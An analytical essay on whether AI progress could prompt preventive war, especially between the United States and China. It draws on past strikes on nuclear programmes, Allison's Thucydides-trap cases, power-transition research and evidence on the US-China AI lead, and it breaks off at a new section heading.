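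After three months of a war whose stated aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspectors would return. But in September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the agency had been unable to verify the programme for over a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. In early November the United States launched new strikes while President Trump claimed progress in talks, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026).

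Iran still has no known nuclear weapon, which the attackers can count as a success. But they can no longer track material that inspectors used to measure. Since they cannot be sure what is left, they have a standing reason to attack again. A state that bombed a rival's data centres could be in the same position if copies of the model survived elsewhere.

The war also shows that preventive attacks are not always followed by quiet, as the raids on Iraq and Syria were. Those countries were poorly placed to fight Israel, whereas Iran could retaliate and did. China or the United States could retaliate on a far greater scale, which is a strong reason not to attack either. But if one of them were attacked, the Iranian war would probably be a better guide than Osirak to what would follow.

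### From reactors to data centres

The record contains too few cases to support a confident forecast. Fuhrmann mentions three occasions on which officials or governments wanted to attack a state that already had nuclear weapons and no attack followed: American calls to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet threats to China in 1969 and Libya's plan to attack Dimona. If each episode had a 30 percent chance of ending in an attack, all three would still have passed peacefully about a third of the time, since 0.7³ is about 0.34. The absence of attacks in these cases is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would consider frighteningly high.

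The cases are also not a random sample. Historians know about a rejected plan only if somebody kept the documents or talked, and some governments may never have started a weapons programme because they expected to be bombed. Attackers chose targets they thought they could destroy, so past strikes were probably more successful than strikes on average targets would have been.

Reactors and enrichment plants are also easier to recognise than AI projects. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues that nuclear technology has observable infrastructure and a narrow range of uses. The civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a superintelligence or running a shopping website. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would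 cripple the programme. A leading AI company might have several large data centres and could rent more.

This difference mostly favours the sceptics, because a leader who isn't sure which targets to bomb has less reason to strike. But it also makes it harder for a state to show that a particular data centre is harmless. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor even though it was officially civilian and under international safeguards.

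Attackers have now hit data centres, though not to stop an AI project. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud-computing sites. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

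Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because of its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the American military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. It is not known whether the attacks affected this computing. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) reported that Iran was also striking airports, ports and residential areas.

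These attacks therefore hit useful targets in a war that had other causes, which makes them poor evidence that a state would start a war over AI. They are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage. Sam Winter-Levy, quoted by Kahn, says an attacker can take one fully offline by disabling some of its cooling equipment. The attacks also make it easier for military planners everywhere to see data centres as normal targets.

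### Would deterrence still hold afterwards?

People who fear a war over AGI can object that the sample is small, but their better objection is that leaders who spared a strong rival could expect to deter it later. Johnson could let China have the bomb because the United States would still have far more bombs. A leader who thought that a rival's AGI would neutralise every missile could not expect deterrence to work. If Whitlark is right that leaders set force aside only when they have that expectation, AGI might remove their reason for restraint. None of the cases in the tables involved a programme that people expected to give its owner a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

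One reply is Fearon's, that a nuclear state could still deter a rival with AGI, though a frightened government might not believe it.

Of the four decisions not to strike, only the American decision on China clearly owed much to confidence about the future. India worried about condemnation and retaliation, the United States worried in 1994 about a terrible war in Korea, and the Soviet Union faced China, a huge country that already had some nuclear weapons. These were mainly risks of the attack itself. A state attacking an unfinished AGI project would still face them in full, though a state that already had AGI might hope to escape them.

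Opponents can answer that the consequences of a strike restrain a leader only if waiting seems bearable. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if a rival's programme seems threatening enough. After the Osirak raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that an Iraqi bomb would have meant "another Holocaust". But Iraq could do little to retaliate. Kennedy came closer to facing a powerful rival whose programme he greatly feared, and he was assassinated before he had to decide whether to strike. History has no clear example of a leader who expected ruin from a nuclear-armed rival's programme and had a workable plan to stop it.

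Iran's experience gives the sceptics some further support. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) paper *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026) suggests the war shows that remaining on the nuclear threshold is foolish. Iran was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but had none to deter them with. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so either could alarm the other with its AI and still have a deterrent.

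The record is therefore decent evidence that leaders are reluctant to attack a nuclear power openly, but weak evidence about what they would do if they believed their own deterrent was about to stop working.

### What would overturn the pattern

Iran could provide the first clear exception to the pattern if it secretly built and tested a nuclear weapon and Israel or the United States kept bombing its nuclear sites. This would be a modest exception, because a handful of untried Iranian weapons would be a much weaker deterrent than China's arsenal. An American strike on North Korea's weapons programme would be stronger evidence against the pattern, since North Korea has had years to build and hide its weapons.

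A strike on an AI facility would matter more if the attacker chose it because of the AI being trained there. The first such target might be in a third country, perhaps one of the large data centres that American companies are building in the Gulf. An attacker might hope that hitting one there would be less dangerous than hitting American soil. If the United States or China openly attacked a data centre in the other's territory in peacetime to slow its progress in AI, that would plainly break the pattern. This would be true even if the attack failed, because the sceptics claim that no leader would risk it.

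Evidence for the sceptics' view could also emerge, though probably decades after the fact. Archives might show that a nuclear power's leaders were convinced a rival was about to gain lasting dominance and had a plan their generals thought would work, but dropped it for fear of nuclear retaliation.

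## Do shifts in power between great states usually end in war?

Past strikes on weapons programmes are weak evidence of how a state would act if it expected a rival to overtake it completely. The history of rising and declining great powers is a closer comparison. The best-known count of such cases suggests that war is the usual result, though this finding depends heavily on which cases are included. Broader statistical studies support a weaker claim, that states are more likely to attack a country if they can expect it to grow stronger.

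### Allison's sixteen cases

The count comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who popularised the term "Thucydides's trap". Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war inevitable. In his 2017 book *Destined for War*, Allison argues that the danger recurs whenever a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He calls war between the United States and China "much more likely than most of us are willing to allow", in a passage quoted in *War with China*, but he does not think it is inevitable.

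*Resources and Methodology*, from Allison's Belfer Center at Harvard, explains how his team chose the cases. They searched standard histories for every rivalry of this kind since about 1500 and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They counted a case as war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year. The centre's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* gives the results.

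| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1400s | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 1500s | France | Habsburgs | War |
| 1500s and 1600s | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War |
| Early 1600s | Habsburgs | Sweden | War |
| Mid to late 1600s | Dutch Republic | England | War |
| Late 1600s to mid-1700s | France | Britain | War |
| Late 1700s and early 1800s | Britain | France | War |
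| Mid-1800s | France and Britain | Russia | War |
| Mid-1800s | France | Germany | War |
| Around 1900 | China and Russia | Japan | War |
| Early 1900s | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 1900s | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | First World War |
| Mid-1900s | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Second World War |
| Mid-1900s | United States | Japan | Second World War |
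| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

Twelve of the 16 cases, or 75 percent, ended in war. All twelve were among the 14 cases from before 1945, and neither of the two later cases led to war.

The later cases are weak evidence that nuclear weapons made the difference. If both had still carried a 12-in-14 risk of war, the chance of both ending peacefully would have been only about 2 percent, so something probably did change. But many things changed at once. The Belfer Center's summary of the Cold War mentions other explanations for the peace, including the distance between the superpowers, better reconnaissance and the cooperation on arms control that began in the 1970s. Germany's rise since 1990 doesn't test nuclear deterrence, because Germany has no nuclear weapons and is an ally of Britain and France. That leaves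 the Cold War, and a single case with the old level of risk would have had a one-in-seven chance of ending peacefully.

### What the count leaves out

Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, objects that Allison never explains what makes a state "rising" or "ruling". Allison's list still counts Britain and France as ruling powers in the 1990s, yet it omits the Spanish-American War of 1898, in which a clearly rising power fought a declining one. Chan also thinks Allison left out many peaceful cases. Germany's economy overtook Russia's, Japan's overtook those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's has since overtaken all five. Adding these nine pairs as peaceful cases would lower the rate of war from 75 to 48 percent.

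Allison could fairly answer that Japan did not threaten to displace Britain merely by having a larger economy. His team responds to the charge of bias by saying that they looked for every case rather than a sample, so the usual selection problems do not arise. That would be a good reply if there were a clear rule for identifying cases, but the Belfer Center acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power.

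At least one of the omissions from Allison's list makes war look too rare. Jack Levy, who studies the causes of war, points out in a roundtable by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) in *H-Diplo* that France had replaced Spain as the dominant power in continental Europe by the end of the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Allison's list leaves out this violent shift.

A 2019 commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS observed that, with so few cases, adding or removing a handful could change the result considerably. The effective sample is even smaller because the Second World War appears twice. In an appendix to his book, Allison lists the complaint that his sample is too small among seven "straw men". Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, takes this to mean Allison acknowledges that the work might not survive statistical scrutiny.

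The count leaves out who attacked and why, which is a bigger problem for anyone forecasting preventive war. By the Belfer Center's own accounts, the rising power struck first in about half of the twelve wars. Sweden landed an army in Germany in 1630, for example, and Japan made surprise attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. Several of the wars also had causes besides the shift in power, such as religion in Sweden's case. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino went further in *Lost in Transition* (2009), arguing that one great power rarely overtakes another, and that such shifts are more often the result of wars than the cause.

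### What larger studies find

Statistical studies can avoid some of these problems by examining many pairs of states, including in years without war. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to the roundtable, reports that such studies consistently find war more likely between states of roughly equal power. The studies offer less support for the idea that the stronger state attacks to stay ahead. According to Rhamey, a 2003 study by Douglas Lemke found such attacks less likely than attacks by a challenger that had already overtaken its rival.

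Levy thinks it is still unclear who starts these wars and when. A.F.K. Organski, who founded this line of research in the 1950s, first argued that challengers attack before they catch up. He and Jacek Kugler later concluded that challengers attack after catching up, but research around 2000 moved back towards his original view.

Equal strength today is also different from an expected change in strength, which drives the commitment problem. Expectations are hard to study because most leaders never wrote down a forecast. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), the political scientists Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson used a statistical model of states' future power to estimate each state's chance of winning a future war. They found that when a state's chance rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it. This is good evidence that preventive war is a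 real pattern and not just historians' interpretation of a few famous cases. But the model estimates what a leader could reasonably have expected, and a frightened leader may have expected something else.

The finding is also consistent with most power shifts ending peacefully, because wars are so rare that even a large proportional increase in risk usually leaves peace far more likely. If a pair of states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of war each year, doubling it would bring the chance over ten years to only about 2 percent.

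In *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub argue that earlier models predicted too many wars because they assumed states knew how power would shift. Governments actually have to guess their future strength from past and present strength. Suppose a country's chance of winning a war suddenly jumps from 50 to 70 percent. If it is certain that the advantage will vanish, it loses 20 percentage points by waiting. If it sees an even chance that the advantage will last, it expects to lose only 10, so it has less reason to attack now. Bas and Schub still find that commitment problems cause wars, but their tests on past power shifts support the idea that a sudden window of opportunity is less likely to lead to war than the earlier models predicted.

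### Declining powers and peaking powers

Theorists disagree about which state is most likely to attack. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great wars usually begin when a militarily dominant state expects a deep and unavoidable decline. A rising state has good reason to wait, since it will be stronger later. When there are several great powers, Copeland thinks only a state with clear military superiority will risk attacking, because it may have to fight all the others. When there are only two, a declining state may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival. His theory is therefore more worrying for a two-power rivalry like the one between the United States and China.

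Hal Brands and Michael Beckley worry more about a state that has risen quickly and is about to stall. In their 2022 book *Danger Zone*, they argue that such a state has great ambitions but expects to lose its chance of achieving them as its economy slows and its neighbours unite against it. Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941 are their main historical examples. They think China, with its slowing growth and ageing population, could be next.

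Allison, Copeland, and Brands and Beckley all cite the First World War as evidence for their theories. Germany was gaining on Britain, expected to lose ground to Russia, and was arguably near its peak. These descriptions are compatible, but they show how easily a theorist can fit a war to a theory after the fact.

The theories differ on which state would be more likely to start a war over AGI. If the United States had AGI and China was catching up, Copeland's theory implies that the United States would be the more likely attacker. This fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Brands and Beckley's theory gives more reason to worry about an attack by China, especially if American AI seemed about to end China's rise.

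### Why Britain gave way to the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s. In 1895 the two countries quarrelled over Venezuela's border with a British colony, and fear of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange. A few weeks later Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, warned his finance minister that war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

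Britain chose to give way to the United States. By the end of 1903, according to the Belfer Center, it had accepted American demands over disputed territory, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal, and received almost nothing in return. British policy was to have as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined, but the navy quietly stopped counting the United States. In 1904 its most senior admiral said that preparing for a war with America was a waste of time because Britain was certain to lose.

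Salisbury understood the case for preventive war. He reflected in 1902 that Britain could have reduced American power to a manageable size by intervening in the Civil War, but that "two such chances are not given to a nation". By the time British leaders were seriously worried about American power, it was too late to check it by force.

Allison, in Cato Unbound's *The Future of U.S.-China Relations Begins at Home* (2018), thinks Britain accommodated the United States mainly because Germany and Russia were closer and more dangerous. He also credits British leaders with recognising that their only vital interest in the Americas was the defence of Canada, so they could give up the rest. The historian Kori Schake, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, puts more weight on a sense of kinship. She argues that Britain and the United States came to resemble each other as Britain became more democratic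 and the United States became an empire, and that the British public saw a war between them as fratricide.

Either explanation makes the case less encouraging for the United States and China, which feel no such kinship and share no enemy as threatening as Germany was to Britain. Schake considers the case the only peaceful change of global leadership in history, and she accepts in CIMSEC's *Bow to the Hegemon* that a statistician could conclude nothing from a single example.

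### Why German leaders risked war in 1914

German fears of Russia before the First World War were unusually specific, because German generals could estimate roughly when their war plan would stop working. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and in 1913 it announced a huge expansion of its army. According to the Belfer Center, Russian soldiers were expected to outnumber German ones by three to one by 1917. Germany planned to fight Russia and its ally France by defeating France quickly and then turning east, assuming Russia would need six weeks to mobilise. New railways, built with French money, were cutting that to two weeks.

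In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, reportedly urged the foreign secretary to bring about a war while Germany could still win it. The foreign secretary did not agree. In June an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally, in whatever it did to Serbia. German leaders were willing to gamble in the way Fearon describes because they feared that their ally would otherwise collapse and leave them helpless in a later war with Russia.

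Allison lists the First World War mainly as a contest between Germany and Britain. Levy thinks that is a mistake, because the two countries' naval race was largely over by 1912 and relations had improved. If he is right, the war belongs in a study of preventive war, but it is poor evidence that a rising power will fight the world's leading one.

### Would a shift caused by AI look like either case?

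Whether a declining state goes to war depends largely on what it expects to lose. Britain gave up its position in a region where it had few vital interests. If AGI mainly made its owner richer and more influential, a rival could adapt as Britain did. German leaders feared that they would soon be unable to defend their country, which is closer to the fear that a rival's AGI would give it a decisive advantage. But they also had a plan they thought might win, and no enemy could destroy their cities within an hour if it failed. A government that wanted to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AGI would share the German leaders' fear but would not have the same hope of victory.

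Speed would probably make an AI-driven shift more dangerous. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. A rising state can make concessions to keep a declining one from fighting, but only up to a limit. Suppose peace saves the two countries damage worth 10 a year. If the declining state loses 4 a year for ten years, its rival can make up the loss and both still gain from peace. If it loses all 40 in one year, the savings cannot cover the loss. The United States took decades to overtake Britain, so Britain could make its concessions one at a time. A shift that took weeks or months, as Brundage fears, would leave little time to bargain. It would also leave little time to prepare an attack, whereas the German army had been working on its plan for years.

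An AI-driven shift would also be harder to measure. German officers could count Russian divisions and railway lines, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI's capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Even traditional measures of power can be wrong. Chan notes that an index based on factors such as population, steel production and soldiers showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed. Bas and Schub's work suggests that such uncertainty tends to favour peace, though not always. Britain and France fought the Crimean War of 1853–56 partly because they feared Russian power, and learned only by fighting that Russia was much weaker than it looked.

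A state may be able to copy its rival's AI, whereas Germany could not copy Russia's population and Britain could not copy the continental size of the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. If they are right, the leading state would be in Germany's position, because its advantage would be disappearing.

### What would make the historical rate informative

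Allison's 75 percent figure would be more useful if researchers set their rules before looking at the outcomes. They would have to decide how to measure power, how close a challenger must come and which pairs of states to consider. They could then list every case that met the rules and record who attacked and whether fear of future weakness was a main reason. The rate of preventive war would almost certainly be well below 75 percent, because the rising power began many of Allison's wars.

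Better rules for selecting cases would not produce many more that involve nuclear powers. To be 95 percent confident that the risk of war in such a case was below 10 percent, a researcher would need 29 cases, all of them peaceful. Allison's team found only 16 cases, nuclear or not, in five centuries.

Detailed studies of nuclear powers in decline could be more helpful than counting more cases. Allison's Cold War case treats the Soviet Union as the rising power, but by the 1980s it was falling behind. Its top military officer, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, warned publicly in 1984 that new conventional weapons were transforming war, and Soviet industry was struggling to match American electronics. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it eventually negotiated cuts in nuclear weapons and withdrew from Eastern Europe. This is probably the best historical evidence that a nuclear superpower can accept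 decline without going to war. But Soviet leaders could still rely on their missiles to deter an invasion, and a government that expected AGI to neutralise its missiles might be less patient.

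## Does gradual and shared progress remove the motive to attack?

The Soviet Union fell behind gradually, which gave its leaders time to adjust. Many sceptics expect AI to shift power in a similar way. They argue that AI improves in small increments, so no single model transforms a country's strength, and that rivals match each increment within months. Turning an increment into factories, weapons and military doctrine takes years, so rivals catch up before the leader can exploit it much. If they are right, being first brings a modest and temporary lead, and the state that comes second does not face permanent subjection.

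### What the first army with AGI could do

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the military part of this argument in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Weisiger leaves aside how soon AGI might arrive and asks what it would do for the first army to have it. AGI could make better and faster decisions than human officers.

Better decisions help less than one might expect because enemies adapt. In any long contest, each side learns to be unpredictable, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. If a defender can guard only one of two mountain passes and secretly chooses which by tossing a coin, even the cleverest attacker will find the open pass only half the time. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, and would still suffer significant losses when it won. An AGI might identify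 the best plan available, but that plan would still be a gamble. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but it also took an enormous risk. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off the German army in the Ardennes.

Choosing which pass to defend by coin toss may not keep the choice secret, because the defender has to move troops there and an AGI with good sensors might see them move. Unpredictability is also little help to an army with much worse weapons. Weisiger's point is therefore strongest against the idea that AGI could win a war by cleverness alone. A newly deployed AGI might also have blind spots that a determined enemy could exploit.

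Weisiger thinks cyberwar is the area where AGI is most likely to outclass people. But AGI would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems. Russia is also a capable attacker with every reason to use all its cyberweapons, and it has not disabled Ukrainian society with them.

Speed could matter more, since AGI might direct swarms of drones faster than any human staff could respond. In Ukraine, however, both sides have countered drones with jammers and nets. Any weapon that gives one side an advantage becomes the other's main target, and modern firepower destroys it quickly. An army run by AGI would therefore be limited by how fast its factories could replace the weapons it lost. In a long war, an army whose AI made each drone twice as effective might have no advantage over a rival that built twice as many.

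Many of the benefits of speed should also arrive before AGI does. Weisiger expects a widening gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't, but expects AGI to add less of an advantage against an advanced opponent that already has good AI. This is more reassuring for China than for a country with an outdated army.

Even a decisive victory might not bring political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military power. Weisiger adds that people who suspected an occupier of using AGI propaganda would probably resist it more fiercely. This is true, but a government can still be terrified of a rival that has no intention of occupying its country but could sink its navy and blockade its ports.

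Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share this view of its limits. If they believe instead that advanced AI will transform war almost immediately, the race could still be destabilising, and war could follow even if they are wrong. Weisiger's argument also treats production as a limit on AGI. If AGI could run mines and factories with little human labour, that limit would loosen, although building the necessary machines would take time.

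### From models to factories and forces

Economic history offers some support for the view that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their economies. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemistry. But the United States was better at training ordinary mechanical engineers and using new machinery across many industries, and it became the leading economic power.

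Ding has since compared the competition over AI to a sprint to build sufficiently advanced AI, followed by a marathon to adopt it. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds that competitors will also have to bear the damage from AI accidents, such as agents that leak secrets or delete a company's code. A country that adopted AI later but managed these risks better could eventually overtake the one that won the sprint. A government that believed this would have a good reason to let its rival go first.

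The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguished progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting organisations to change how they operate. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

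Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they still think the speed of its effects will be determined by how quickly people and organisations change. This version of the argument is harder to refute because it does not depend on slow technical progress. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI might become very good at writing code long before it could judge whether a new military doctrine would work in battle.

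Armed forces also have institutional reasons for being slow to adopt AI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, lists five races between the United States and China, only one of which is the race to build AGI. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models, buy technology slowly and resist changing how they work. They think China has an advantage in turning commercial technology into military power. China also leads the world in installing industrial robots.

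Adoption figures are consistent with a long competition that has barely begun. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they made at least moderate use of AI agents, which can act on their own, and only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Since the survey left out companies that don't use AI, the figures for whole economies must be lower. Still, a quarter is a large share for a technology that was a novelty two years earlier.

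AI may well spread faster than electricity did, for two reasons. First, AI can write much of the software an organisation needs to use it, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors themselves. Second, countries at war change faster than companies in peacetime. Ukraine made few drones before Russia invaded in 2022, but by 2024 it was making more than a million a year. A government that feared for its survival might adopt AI at closer to that speed.

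### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These figures and the others below cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies may have better unreleased ones.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can depend heavily on the choice of test. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI (2026) estimated about eight. On a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting software in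 another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can prepare for a public test much more easily than for a private one, so CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model released in June was about as capable as an American model from the previous December.

Researchers who compare scores instead of dates tend to find a smaller gap between American and Chinese models. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

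Models with similar scores can differ greatly in what they can do. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published tests of its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in browser software, the best American models managed to run any code they liked in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

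These results matter because hacking is the area where Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to outclass people. But the lead there may not last. By late October a DeepSeek model had come second in the world on a cybersecurity test run by the company Artificial Analysis, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

A revised test can also change the measured gap without any change in the models. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its general index. On a new version of the index in September, the same two models scored 44 and 50, according to figures archived by the newsletter The Code. Converting points into months adds more uncertainty because, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at irregular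 intervals. The estimated lag depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the nearest higher-scoring American model, compares it with the nearest lower-scoring one, or fits smooth lines to both countries' results.

Progress also spreads through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months in an earlier study. In cybersecurity, UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. A government with enough chips can therefore run models nearly as capable as the best American ones of half a year ago, without building or stealing them.

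Chips are the largest American advantage. In January 2026 Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Chinese developers have partly made up for this gap by training their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of distillation.

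The United States is now trying to close both routes. By late November, new American rules on overseas data centres and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation were delaying major Chinese models, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The gap could be nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

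Nine months would be only two months more than the average since 2023. But these restrictions are meant to stop China from sharing in American progress, and sceptics expect shared progress to keep the peace. The better the restrictions work, the weaker this part of the case that preventive war is unlikely becomes.

### Combining the lead with the time it takes to use it

A seven-month lead in AI models need not mean much on a battlefield. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of AI transforms an army at a steady rate over five years. If the United States starts seven months before China and both proceed at the same speed, the American lead will never exceed about 12 percent of the full transformation, because seven months is about 12 percent of five years. But if the transformation takes only six months, the American army will finish before the Chinese army starts.

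Only the second case would frighten a rival, and it requires drastically cutting the time needed to adopt AI. A longer lead in models could not easily have the same effect. Even if China were 14 months behind, the longest gap that Epoch AI has measured, a five-year transformation would leave its army only 23 percent behind.

Faster adoption could even give the military lead to the country that was behind in AI. If China, with its factories and robots, could transform its army in three years while the United States took five, China would overtake the United States about 18 months after the Americans began. The United States would then be the declining power, despite having built the better model first.

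### If AI speeds up AI research

People who fear preventive war reply that a lead of a few months may grow. Patell and Guest mention that an initial advantage could compound, and Clark expects preventive attacks to become more likely if self-improving AI can change the military balance very quickly.

A lead can become far more dangerous even if it stays the same length in months. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead, and once a laboratory reaches a certain level, its AI makes research five times as fast. In the six months before China reaches that level, the Americans do research that would previously have taken 30 months. China then speeds up too and remains six months behind, but the difference in ability between the two countries' models is now five times as great.

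The leading companies gave conflicting evidence on this in 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but only very large errors in the ratings could account for such a steep rise.

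Even so, leading 26 percent of the work need not speed up research by a large factor. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If the share rose to 90 percent, research could be ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come near the end of the process, so a modest effect today is weak evidence of what will happen once AI does almost everything. Laboratories would also need enough chips to run all the experiments their AI proposed, and the United States has a large advantage in chips.

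In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

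In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This seems to contradict the October report, but both could be true. The gains may have come after the period the report covered. If the remaining problems are harder, AI's help may also have become essential just to keep progress steady. Until Google DeepMind publishes figures supporting the remark, the October measurements should count for more.

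Outside measurements don't settle whether progress is gradual. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced at a steady 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this ability have advanced at only 6 points a year. So a single new technique more than doubled the pace, but progress has been steady since.

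On balance, the evidence up to December 2026 suggests that AI is doing much more of AI research than before, but has not yet caused one country's lead to grow explosively. That supports the sceptics of preventive war for now, but it would be unwise to rely on it for long, because Claude's share of Anthropic's work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

Faster research also wouldn't remove the delays that Weisiger and Ding describe. A laboratory could produce five generations of AI in a year while the army was still learning to use the first. But faster research could quickly produce better cyberweapons, and if AI learned to design and run factories, the delays might shrink.

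### A short lead might tempt the leader

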